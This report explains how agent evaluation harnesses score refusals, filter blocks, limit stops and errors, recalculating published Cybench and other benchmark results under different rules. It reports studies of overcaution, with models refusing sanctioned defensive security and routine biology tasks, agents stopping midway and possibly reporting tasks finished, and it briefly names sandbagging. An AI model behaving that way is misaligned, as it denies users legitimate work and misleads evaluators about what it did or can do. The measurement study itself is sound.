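# How agent evaluations count refusals and stopped runs, and when their scores can be compared

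## How an agent evaluation runs, stops and is scored

An agent evaluation measures how well an AI model carries out a task that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or breaking into a practice server. A language model only takes in text and returns text, so separate software, called the harness, has to give it the task, run the commands in its output, feed the results back, stop it at some point and pass whatever it produced to a scorer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries among the harness's parts. In this report, the term also covers the limits on how long the model may work and the hand-over to the scorer.

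The usual result of an agent evaluation is a success rate, the fraction of attempts that succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports this measure most often, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The harness's rules determine what counts in the numerator and denominator, and sometimes they determine most of the result. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave several models the hacking challenges of a benchmark called Cybench. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. The researchers call its score "a policy-filter outcome rather than evidence of zero underlying capability". The same model earned 88.4% of the available points on a set of defensive security questions.

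### One attempt from start to finish

Kassianik and colleagues ran their tests in Inspect, an open-source harness from AISI. Inspect changes every few days, and the behaviour described here is from around version 0.3.287 (31 October 2026), the latest in AISI's *Changelog* (2026).

AISI describes an Inspect evaluation as having a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset typically pairs an input (the prompt) with a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). In a capture-the-flag task, a standard computer security exercise, the input describes a vulnerable system and the target is the "flag", a string of characters that an intruder could find there. The solver produces the answer. In an agent evaluation, the solver is a loop that calls the model repeatedly, most commonly ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting").

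The loop starts with a system message, followed by a user message that gives the task. The default system message in AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes the model as a helpful assistant with several tools and instructs it to call the submit() tool once it has an answer. The model's reply can include hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. Inspect runs the command in a sandbox (a sealed-off container or virtual machine), adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

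Each of these calls to the model is a turn. One turn often adds several messages, because the tool's output also counts as a message. A cap of 100 messages therefore stops an attempt much sooner than a cap of 100 turns.

If the model finds a candidate flag, it submits it by calling submit(). By default, the ReAct agent allows one submission and then ends the loop. Evaluators can allow more, in which case the scorer checks each submission and the model continues after a wrong one. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three, and their scorer accepted any submission containing the target, ignoring case.

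Sometimes the model replies without calling any tool. Often this is an oversight: the model writes that it is about to run a command and then doesn't. Inspect responds by sending the model a stock user message with instructions to proceed using its best judgement, or to call submit() if it has finished. If the evaluator has switched off the submit tool, the reply ends the loop instead. This matters for refusals because a refusal in words is also a reply with no tool call.

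An attempt is everything from the first prompt to the score. Inspect calls a task a "sample" and each repetition of it an "epoch", so an attempt is one sample in one epoch. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of Cybench's 39 challenges, for a total of 117 attempts per model. A run is one execution of the whole evaluation under one configuration. AISI's *inspect_ai* lists about a hundred settings for the function that starts a run, and around a dozen of them govern limits, errors and refusals.

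### The ways an attempt can end

The end state of an attempt is the recorded reason it stopped, which can be a submitted answer, a refusal, a limit or an error. In a limit stop, the harness ends the attempt because it has reached a cap on messages, turns, tokens, time or cost. By default, the ReAct agent also stops when the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and it makes sense to count these as limit stops. An error is a failure in the evaluation system, such as a crashed sandbox, a failed connection or a bug in the evaluator's code.

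Refusals are harder to identify because they reach the harness in several forms, and only one has a marker that software can read without interpreting prose.

Some providers run a safety classifier alongside the model, and a filter refusal occurs when that classifier blocks a request or cuts off a reply. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer receives a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The reply is empty if the block came before any output. If the block came partway through, the reply may contain a fragment, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. Inspect converts Anthropic's stop reason to its own, "content_filter". A filter refusal is weak evidence that a task was dangerous, since Anthropic warns that benign security work and beneficial life-science work can also trigger the classifiers.

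In a model refusal, the model itself declines in ordinary text. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that GPT 5.1 Codex Max gave the same one-sentence apology every time, while the other models that refused every task explained their reasons. The ReAct loop treats both kinds of refusal as a reply without a tool call and sends its message asking the model to proceed. The model may then start work, or it may keep declining until a limit ends the attempt.

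A model can refuse through the submit tool. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts by nine anonymised models at capture-the-flag tasks. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, "B4", were about 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically submitted these refusals as flags, and it called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness didn't limit submissions, so it kept marking the refusals as wrong flags and prompting B4 for another flag.

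So the end state depends on the harness as much as on the model. Suppose a model declines at every opportunity. If it declines in plain text and the submit tool is on, Inspect records a limit stop. If it declines through submit() and the harness allows one submission, the record shows a wrong answer. If the submit tool is off, the loop ends after the first reply and, as in the other two cases, the record doesn't contain the word "refusal".

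Either kind of refusal can also come midway through a task. Each turn is a new request to the provider, so a filter may let thirty requests through and block the next, after the model has explored the system and written half an exploit. AISI also found that three of its nine models worked on some tasks for a while and then stopped engaging. They claimed the task was impossible, asked the user for help, gave the user instructions, or summed up their progress and made no more tool calls. AISI calls these "eventual soft refusals", but some may not be refusals, since a model that says a task is impossible may just be stuck and mistaken.

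A model can also submit a partial or diluted answer, such as general advice in place of a working solution, or a solution with the sensitive step left out. The harness receives a normal submission with a normal stop reason, so the record doesn't show whether the model was deliberately cautious or did poor work, and often the text of the answer doesn't either.

### What the scorer does with each ending

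By default, Inspect sends refused attempts to the scorer like any other attempt. AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a filter refusal as "just another model output". The ReAct agent stops unless the evaluator has asked for retries, and the scorer grades whatever work exists at that point. The grade is typically zero, and AISI points out that this zero can't be told apart from a genuine failure at the task.

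According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, the scorer also grades attempts stopped by a limit, nearly always as incorrect. These stops do not count as errors. An attempt can pass only if its output already satisfies the scorer when the limit stops it.

By default, Inspect aborts the whole run after one error, according to AISI's *Handling Errors*. Evaluators can set a tolerance, for example up to 10% of samples, so that Inspect continues and leaves the failed attempts unscored. Unscored attempts don't count towards the accuracy. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. One is correct, one is incorrect, one ends in a scoring error, and on the last a grader model (a second model that marks the answers) returns a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the first two samples. If the third sample had instead failed while the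 agent was still working, and the evaluator had turned on a setting that scores such attempts on their partial results, a score of "incorrect" would have lowered the accuracy to 1/3.

When another switch, fail_on_refusal, is on, a block by the content filter raises an error. If the run tolerates errors, the attempt is then left out of the score instead of counting as zero. The switch responds only to the "content_filter" stop reason, so an attempt in which the model declines in its own words still counts as zero. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore get quite different scores if one model's refusals come from a filter and the other's come from the model itself.

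Like Inspect, the MASEval harness separates the agent's faults from infrastructure faults, according to its documentation page *Exception handling*. By default, MASEval scores an attempt in which the agent passed the wrong type of input to a tool, and leaves out one in which a database connection failed. But it also leaves out attempts that time out, whereas in Inspect missing the deadline lowers the agent's score.

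Readers can rarely reconstruct any of this from the published score. Inspect lets a scorer label a response "no answer" instead of "incorrect" and give "refusal" as the reason. But "no answer" and "incorrect" both score zero, and by default Inspect drops the "no answer" label when it averages repeated attempts at a task.

When some attempts are unscored, averaging within each task first can give a different result from pooling all scored attempts. Suppose a model attempts two tasks twice each. On the first task, it succeeds once and the other attempt is unscored. On the second, it fails both times. Pooling the three scored attempts gives 1/3. Inspect instead averages within each task, which gives 1.0 and 0.0, then averages those two values and reports 1/2.

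### Counting the endings

A little notation helps to keep the rules apart. For a run of N attempts,

N = S + R + L + E + F

where S is the number of successes, R refusals, L limit stops, E errors and F all other failures, chiefly wrong answers. The raw success rate is S/N. The success rate excluding refusals is S/(N − R). Inspect's default, in a run that tolerates errors, comes to S/(N − E) when there is one attempt per task.

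The equation holds only if every attempt gets exactly one label, but many attempts qualify for two. B4's long transcripts, for example, were both refusals and runs that the harness cut off. Their label depends on which condition the harness checks first.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, each capped at 50 turns. It submits the right flag in 40 attempts and a wrong one in 15. The provider's filter blocks 20. In 10 more, the model declines in words on every turn until it reaches the cap, and in another 10 it works steadily but runs out of turns. The sandbox crashes in the remaining 5. Two harnesses label these transcripts, and both check for successes first and then for errors. Harness A next checks whether the attempt reached the cap, and then checks for a filter's stop reason. Harness B checks for refusals before it checks the cap, and it searches the model's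 text as well as the stop reason.

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (S) | 40 | 40 |
| Refusals (R) | 20 | 30 |
| Limit stops (L) | 20 | 10 |
| Errors (E) | 5 | 5 |
| Other failures (F) | 15 | 15 |
| Raw success rate, S/N | 40% | 40% |
| Excluding refusals, S/(N − R) | 50% | 57% |
| Excluding refusals and errors, S/(N − R − E) | 53% | 62% |

If each harness reports the success rate excluding refusals, the model gets 50% from one and 57% from the other, under the same metric name and from identical transcripts. The raw success rate is 40% in both because the order of the later checks does not change S.

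A harness that checks for refusals before successes can lower S. Suppose that in 4 of the 40 successful attempts the model declined at first, received the message asking it to proceed, and then solved the task. A harness that searches the whole transcript for a refusal before checking the answer would count 36 successes and 34 refusals, and even the raw rate would fall to 36%.

Kassianik and colleagues used both kinds of rule in one paper. On Cybench they counted refusals only among failed attempts, so the labels never overlap. On the defensive questions they flagged any attempt with a refusal anywhere in its transcript, so a flagged attempt could still earn points. The two refusal counts therefore measure slightly different things, and R for the defensive questions cannot be used in the sum above.

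A real harness also affects the transcripts it labels, because it can end an attempt early. The invented example leaves this out. Kassianik and colleagues set their harness to abort an attempt at the first refusal it detected in the loop, which would have prevented the four late successes. Inspect's default would have let those attempts continue if the model had refused in words, but the ReAct agent would have stopped if a filter had blocked the request.

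Once a harness has counted R, evaluators can handle it in four ways. They can count a refusal as a failure, as Kassianik and colleagues did on Cybench. They can treat it as missing evidence, as in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of agents on biosecurity tasks, which leaves refused and errored runs out of the denominator of its pass rate and reports refusals separately. They can have the harness retry the request or pass it to a second model (known as fallback). Inspect's ReAct agent does neither by default, although AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* gives a more elaborate agent in the same package three retries by default. Finally, they can count a refusal as correct on tasks that a model ought to turn down.

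## Counting a refusal as a failure

The simplest rule is to score a refused attempt as zero, like a wrong answer, and publish the raw success rate, S/N. Inspect does this by default, so some evaluators probably apply the rule without having chosen it, though there are good reasons to choose it.

### What the customer gets

Many people read benchmark scores to decide which model to use, and the product they can buy includes the provider's safety filter. If the filter blocks a task, the customer doesn't get it done, even if the model could have done it without the filter. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, points out that a score taken without the filter describes a version of the model that the public can't use.

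This matters more because models refuse legitimate requests as well as malicious ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges with language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%), which are central to a defender's job. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

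Those models all date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Sources also differ on what the 12.2% covers. In the paper, it combines outright refusals with vague answers that avoid anything actionable. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI, gives 12.2% as the rate of outright refusals alone and adds that counting vague answers would raise it. If the paper's description is right, the rate of outright refusals was below 12.2%.

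These were also single exchanges, not agent tasks. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage in agent tasks, because a person who is refused can do the job by hand, while an agent may stop partway through an incident and even report that it has finished.

Some direct evidence on agents comes from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and collected 10,552 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 across its benchmarks. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It refused almost everything on dangerous topics such as viral escape, but it also refused work with less obvious risks, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. The median such attempt had already run four shell commands, so the user can lose work in progress as well as the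 answer.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found a correlation of 0.91, across models, between refusal rates on routine tasks and on red-team tasks, which were written to pose a real biosecurity risk. Models that refused more of the dangerous work also tended to refuse more of the routine work, so a stricter filter doesn't seem to be better at telling the two apart. A success rate that leaves out refusals would hide the routine refusals from the people whose work is refused.

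### A fixed denominator

The raw success rate also gives every model the same denominator. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which tests agents on 105 command-line tasks, instead leaves a task out of a model's denominator if the model has no valid result on it. GPT-6.1 Sol has no valid result on 7 tasks, because its provider refused them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has none on 15, because of 12 refusals and 3 empty responses. The two models are therefore scored on 98 and 90 tasks, and the other four on all 105. The refused tasks mostly concern system security. Excluding them raises Sonnet 5.5's score if they are harder than average and lowers it if they are easier.

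The raw rate keeps every attempt in the denominator, so a scorer only has to check whether the model found the flag, not why it failed. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of penetration testing, reruns refused requests and doesn't count them as capability failures, so someone has to judge which responses are refusals. It counts a response as a refusal only if the model clearly didn't attempt the task. That rule is sensible, but two people could apply it differently to a minimal attempt.

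Because the raw rate counts refusals as failures, nobody can raise it by relabelling failures as refusals. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails the other 60. If it declines 30 of the tasks it would have failed, its success rate excluding refusals rises from 40% to 57% (40/70), although it has solved nothing new. An evaluator could produce the same rise by widening the definition of a refusal. The raw rate stays at 40% in both cases. Excluding refusals creates this incentive even if no developer has ever acted on it. However, the raw rate gives developers a reason to loosen a filter even where the filter is right, because every refusal of a solvable task lowers the score.

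### The Cybench and BOTS study

Kassianik and colleagues applied the rule to several models that refuse often, in runs from May to July 2026. They used Cybench, which tests offence with 117 attempts per model, and version 1 of Splunk's Boss of the SOC (BOTS), which tests defence. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. In BOTS, the model searches the logs of two attacks, a website defacement and a ransomware infection, and answers 31 scored questions about them, three times each. Because 23 of the questions depend on earlier ones, the prompt supplies the earlier answers. A perfect set of answers earns 10,300 points, and taking hints lowers the score.

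On Cybench, the harness counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase and no tool call, or if the stop reason is "content_filter". The tool-call condition is presumably there to avoid counting replies in which a model voices a doubt but carries on working. The first refusal the harness detects ends the attempt, which scores zero.

The table gives results for five models. Its counts of solved attempts and other failures are calculated from the published success rates and refusal counts.

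| | Solved | Refused | Other failures | Cybench success rate | BOTS points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% | 88.4% |

(For GPT-5.5, 110 out of 117 is 94.0%, the figure in some of the paper's other tables.)

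Every failure by GPT-5.5, Sol and Fable was a refusal, as were all but one of Terra's. Fable's refusals all came from the provider's filter. Of the five models, only Luna often tried a challenge and failed it. So the Cybench ranking mostly shows how often each model or its filter refused. Terra and Sol are far behind GPT-5.5 on offence but well ahead of it on defence.

Even with a fixed denominator, the score depends partly on judgement, because the harness classifies replies while the attempt is in progress. If it wrongly classifies a reply as a refusal, a possible success can become a failure.

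On BOTS, the researchers let attempts that contained a refusal earn points, and 5 of Fable's 93 attempts contained one. Under the Cybench rule, those five attempts would have scored zero, which would have lowered Fable's score by about five percentage points at most if those questions carried average weight. That is a small change, but the same rule could move a model far down the table on a benchmark where many attempts earn points despite a refusal.

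### Provider errors

The same paper counts some technical errors as failures. Six of MiniMax M3's attempts at Cybench broke off because of the provider or its API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model). In four, the API kept timing out until the harness ran out of retries. One attempt lost its connection, and one received a response that the software couldn't parse. Kassianik and colleagues kept all six in the denominator because they wanted the score to measure "the deployed model-provider system", not the model's accuracy when it receives a valid response. They reported a success rate of 76.5%, which would have been about 81% without the six attempts.

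(The published figure doesn't quite fit this description. With 117 attempts in the denominator, 89 successes give 76.1% and 90 give 76.9%, so the denominator or the averaging must have differed somehow.)

This is consistent with counting refusals as failures, because a customer whose request times out is no better off than one whose request is blocked. But the argument only covers errors that customers would also encounter. That includes a timeout at the provider but not a crash in the evaluator's own sandbox, and a lost connection could be the fault of either side. The fixed denominator was supposed to make it unnecessary to determine why an attempt failed, but evaluators still have to do so for errors.

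*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Before breaking down how agents fail, it removes trials that ended in runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and similar faults. These trials made up roughly 27% of the total. If they had all counted as failures, the quality of the infrastructure would have greatly affected the scores.

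An evaluator can also keep the denominator fixed without scoring errors as zero. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, leaves interrupted runs unscored and fills each empty slot with a continuation or a new run. With eight agents and three runs on each of 32 tasks, it scored 768 runs and discarded 215 API failures. It selects runs only by completion time and run status, so nobody can keep rerunning a task until the score looks good. However, the scores don't reflect the provider's unreliability, which a paying customer would have noticed.

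By contrast, *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives a zero to any episode that crashes or times out, then moves on. One comparison runs several agent harnesses on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and keeps each harness's own loop. Hermes tries a failed model call up to three times, whereas the benchmark adds no retries for ZeroClaw, so the same brief outage at the provider could give ZeroClaw a zero and leave Hermes's score unaffected. That is fair in a comparison of finished products, since retrying is part of a harness's job, but the difference in scores would not reflect the model.

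### Other benchmarks and leaderboards that use the rule

Evaluators often state the rule in an appendix or a footnote. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gives it in a note to the main results table, with the number of refusals for each model affected. The models in this benchmark predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's action rather than acting as agents themselves, but the scoring problem is the same. Only four of the 20 models refused, all of them Claude models, with 3,696 refusals in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 tasks and still came third with 26.35%. Claude Opus 5 refused 1,044 and scored 15.93%, below the older Claude Opus 4.8, which refused nothing and scored 20.04%. Without the refusal counts, a reader would probably conclude that Opus 5 was worse at the task than Opus 4.8.

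*MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover vulnerabilities. It replays each agent's exploit to see whether it triggers the flaw, and if a filter stops the agent from building the exploit, the run counts as a miss. Among runs with available transcripts, the provider's filter intervened in 25.0% of those by Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of those by Claude Opus 5, both in the Claude Code harness, and in none of those by the three other models. The paper acknowledges that the two Claude scores combine the ability to build an exploit with the effect of the filter, and it doesn't estimate what the scores would be without the filter.

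Counting refusals as failures barely changes a score when refusals are rare. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, counts both a content-filter stop and a bug in the benchmark's scoring code as failures by its agent. Each happened once in 361 tasks, so together they lower the headline score by about half a percentage point at most. Slightly understating the score is safer than overstating it when researchers report on their own system.

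Leaderboards have faced this problem since Fable 5 came out. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported frequent refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company had Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th. An average over many subjects can therefore hide frequent refusals in one of them.

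Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives similar pairs of scores, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks:

| Benchmark | Answers from the fallback models included | Fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, so more than half of the successes in the first column came from attempts that Fable 5.1 did not complete alone.

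### Capability and the deployed system

One objection to counting a refusal as a failure is that it doesn't show what the model can do. Kassianik and colleagues raise this themselves, attributing Fable's 0% on Cybench to a policy filter and warning that "policy refusals can dominate offensive scores". Their BOTS results partly support them, since Fable scored 88.4% and clearly can do security work. BOTS is old and public, so Fable may have memorised some answers, but it earned only 14.6% of the points when the researchers took away its tools and gave it only the questions. Most of its 88.4% must therefore have come from investigating the logs or using the earlier answers in the prompt. But BOTS requires a model to answer questions about an attack, not carry one out, so Fable's offensive ability remains unmeasured.

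*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) includes RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Fable refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and scored 0.36%, while three other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%. The paper describes Fable's score as "a measure of what survives a near-total refusal wall". The score is not evidence that Fable is bad at diagnosis.

In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) objects to how counting refusals as failures affects model rankings. His benchmark consists of logic puzzles hidden in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, but the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts on the 14 that produced an answer. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted some of those in prose. Since refusals vary with the model and the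 wording of the task, Eisner argues that a leaderboard that scores them as failures partly reflects how often each model gets past refusals and filters, which he calls "a hidden filter-survival axis". He proposes treating such scores as lower bounds, but his main table averages over all 600 puzzles and ranks Fable 5.1 last, with a score of 0.023.

Eisner's criticism is right about unlabelled scores, but publishing the refusal counts largely answers it, because the axis is then no longer hidden. The remaining question is what the score is for. The 9.4% on Cybench correctly describes what the researchers' account could get from GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 July 2026, but it badly understates how well Sol can hack. Sol scored 87.2% about two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the account, although other conditions may also have changed. Mistaking a low score for low ability is most serious in a risk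 assessment, where a reader might conclude that a model is harmless when the protection actually comes from a filter that some customers don't face.

The deployed-system reading has its own difficulty because there isn't just one deployed system. The system varies with verification and the route of access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps passed Fable 5's flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, whereas the API returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. A zero for a refused task is therefore accurate for some API customers but too harsh for people using the app. The refusal rate also varies with the harness. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code, whereas Claude Opus 5 had generally refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi.

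Providers also adjust their filters after release, so these scores go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Filters can also get stricter, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with added safeguards. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, then retested the model. Its score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, which Mercor attributes to the safeguards, while its score on office-style agent tasks hardly changed (43.6% before, 43.3% after). Customers therefore need to know the test date, account type and harness before they can rely on a filtered model's raw success rate.

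## Treating a refusal as missing evidence about capability

People who judge whether a model is dangerous want to know what it could do, whether or not it agrees to do it. A refused attempt doesn't show this. The model never tried the task, or stopped before finishing it, so a score of zero records a failure that nobody observed. On this view, the attempt is missing data, like a blank on a questionnaire.

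*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are. It treats a score that leaves out refusals as describing how a model performs when it is willing to do the task. The researchers found no common protocol in their field, so they calculate every ranking twice, once counting refusals as zero and once leaving them out.

### Refusals in a safety decision

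A customer who underestimates a model misses out on a useful tool. The consequences are more serious when a developer or government underestimates a model's hacking ability, because they may release the model with too few precautions, and then the filter may fail.

An assessment may also count the filter twice. A developer will normally cite its filter as one reason a release is safe. If the same filter has already lowered the capability score, the assessor may conclude that the model isn't very capable and so doesn't need a strong filter. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators separates claims about whether the model can plausibly do something from claims about how well its safeguards hold up. The playbook lists refusals among the hazards that can make a result invalid, alongside contamination (the model has already seen the answers) and sandbagging (it underperforms on purpose). It asks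 evaluators to report whether refusals occurred, how many samples they compromised, and how confirmed cases affected the scoring, but it doesn't prescribe a formula.

Evaluators have to look for refusals before they can count them. UK AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well as outcome statistics, partly to catch problems that would undermine its claims about what agents can do.

However, some refused attempts contain evidence about capability. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models on computer security requests that could help either attackers or defenders. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate, so they contain no evidence about its ability. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, used an average of 246,873 tokens before refusing. A transcript that long may show that the model had nearly solved the task or that it was far from solving it, and an evaluator who discards the transcript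 loses that evidence.

### Three ways to handle the missing attempts

As before, N is the number of attempts, S the successes and R the refusals. Let p be the fraction of refused attempts that would have succeeded if the model had gone ahead. Without refusals, the success rate would have been

(S + pR) / N

Nobody observes p, so every rule for refusals amounts to an assumption about it. The raw success rate, S/N, assumes that p is zero. The success rate excluding refusals, S/(N − R), assumes that the refused attempts would have gone exactly as well as the others. (Setting p to S/(N − R) in the formula gives S/(N − R) again.)

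An evaluator who excludes refusals should also publish the refusal rate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* does this, and calculates its refusal rates over all attempts, including those it leaves out of the pass rate. If only refusals are excluded, a reader can convert between the two success rates: where r is the refusal rate and q is the success rate excluding refusals, the raw success rate over all attempts is q(1 − r).

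A more cautious evaluator can report bounds instead of guessing p. The rate is S/N if every refused attempt would have failed and (S + R)/N if every one would have succeeded. These bounds differ by R/N, the refusal rate, so they are useful for a model that refuses 5% of attempts but nearly useless for one that refuses 90%. The upper bound matters more for a risk assessment.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, applies much the same idea to a correlation. Two models had no usable result on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. Without them, the researchers found a correlation of 0.725 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general capability. They then filled in the two missing results with a grid of possible values. The correlation stayed positive, ranging from 0.456 to 0.784, but at the lowest value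 its 95% interval included zero (−0.215 to 0.905), so the two missing results were enough to make the conclusion uncertain.

The third option is to rerun the tasks with access under which the model doesn't refuse. A provider can verify the evaluator's account or supply a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version for its evaluation (METR, 2026).

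A second run without the filter is the best of the three because it replaces an assumption about p with data. But it depends on the provider's cooperation, and the result no longer describes what an ordinary customer gets. The model itself may still decline some tasks, so a report on the second run needs its own refusal count.

### Excluding refusals in Inspect

Inspect's fail_on_refusal setting, which AISI added on 16 September 2026, lets evaluators exclude filter refusals by turning them into errors. The error message includes the model's name and the category of the refusal. If each task is attempted once, no other errors occur and the model doesn't refuse in its own words, the reported accuracy is S/(N − R), where S is the number of tasks solved, N is the total number of tasks and R is the number of filter refusals.

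Several other settings can undo this. Inspect stops a run at the first error by default, so AISI advises combining fail_on_refusal with a setting that tolerates errors. With a 10% tolerance, a run with 10 filter refusals in 117 attempts finishes normally, but one with 39 does not.

Another setting, score_on_error, sends failed attempts to the scorer once any retries have run out, according to AISI. A refused attempt then usually scores zero, so an evaluator who turns on both settings gets the raw success rate again, with the refusals labelled as errors in the log.

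Turning on fail_on_refusal can also remove attempts in which the tested model didn't refuse. If an evaluator turns it on for the whole run, it also applies to any grader model. If the grader's own filter blocked a transcript full of exploit code, the resulting error would remove an attempt that the tested model had finished, and perhaps passed. Evaluators can avoid this by switching the setting off for the grader.

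With several attempts per task, the reported figure can also differ slightly from S/(N − R), because AISI's default method first averages within each task and drops any task on which the filter blocked every attempt.

Inspect has also changed how it handles some refusals when fail_on_refusal is off. Updates on 30 August and 1 October 2026 reclassified certain OpenAI safety blocks, including those for biological risk, from errors to content-filter stops. In a run that tolerates errors, older versions left these attempts out of the score, while newer versions typically count them as zero.

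### The Cybench scores recalculated

This table shows the effect of each rule on the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues. The raw rates are theirs, and the other figures are new calculations from their counts. The table includes DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model that refused nothing, for comparison.

| | Raw, S/N | Excluding refusals, S/(N − R) | Bounds, S/N to (S + R)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
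| GPT-5.5 | 110/117 = 94.0% | 110/110 = 100% | 94.0% to 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101/117 = 86.3% | 101/117 = 86.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93/117 = 79.5% | 93/107 = 86.9% | 79.5% to 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77/117 = 65.8% | 77/78 = 98.7% | 65.8% to 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11/117 = 9.4% | 11/11 = 100% | 9.4% to 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0/117 = 0% | 0/0, undefined | 0% to 100% |

From highest to lowest raw success rate, the three GPT-5.6 models are Luna, Terra and Sol, and excluding refusals reverses that order. DeepSeek v4 Flash has a higher raw success rate than all three but falls below them when refusals are excluded, though it trails Luna by only 0.6 points.

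Sol's 100% is based on only 11 attempts. With three attempts at each of 39 challenges, those 11 successes came from at least 4 challenges and at most 11. Sol may never have started work on the other 28 or more. It averaged 1.4 tool calls per attempt over the whole run, so it can't have done much work in most of the attempts it refused. Excluding refusals leaves Fable with no score. "No data" is a more accurate entry than 0%, but it leaves Fable unranked.

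The bounds give less striking but more reliable results. GPT-5.5's lowest possible rate, 94.0%, is above Luna's highest, 88.0%, so GPT-5.5 did better than Luna whatever the refused attempts would have produced. It also did better than DeepSeek v4 Flash. The bounds don't show how Luna, Terra and Sol rank, or whether any of them is better than DeepSeek v4 Flash. Fable can't be ranked against any of the other models.

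Even these comparisons don't account for chance. Kassianik and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 39 challenges to estimate how much GPT-5.5's raw rate might vary with a different selection. Their 95% interval runs from 87.2% to 99.2%, and its lower end is just below Luna's upper bound.

### Which attempts go missing

The weakness of excluding refused attempts is that it assumes they were like the others. Filters block tasks based on their content rather than at random, and a task's content may be related to how hard it is.

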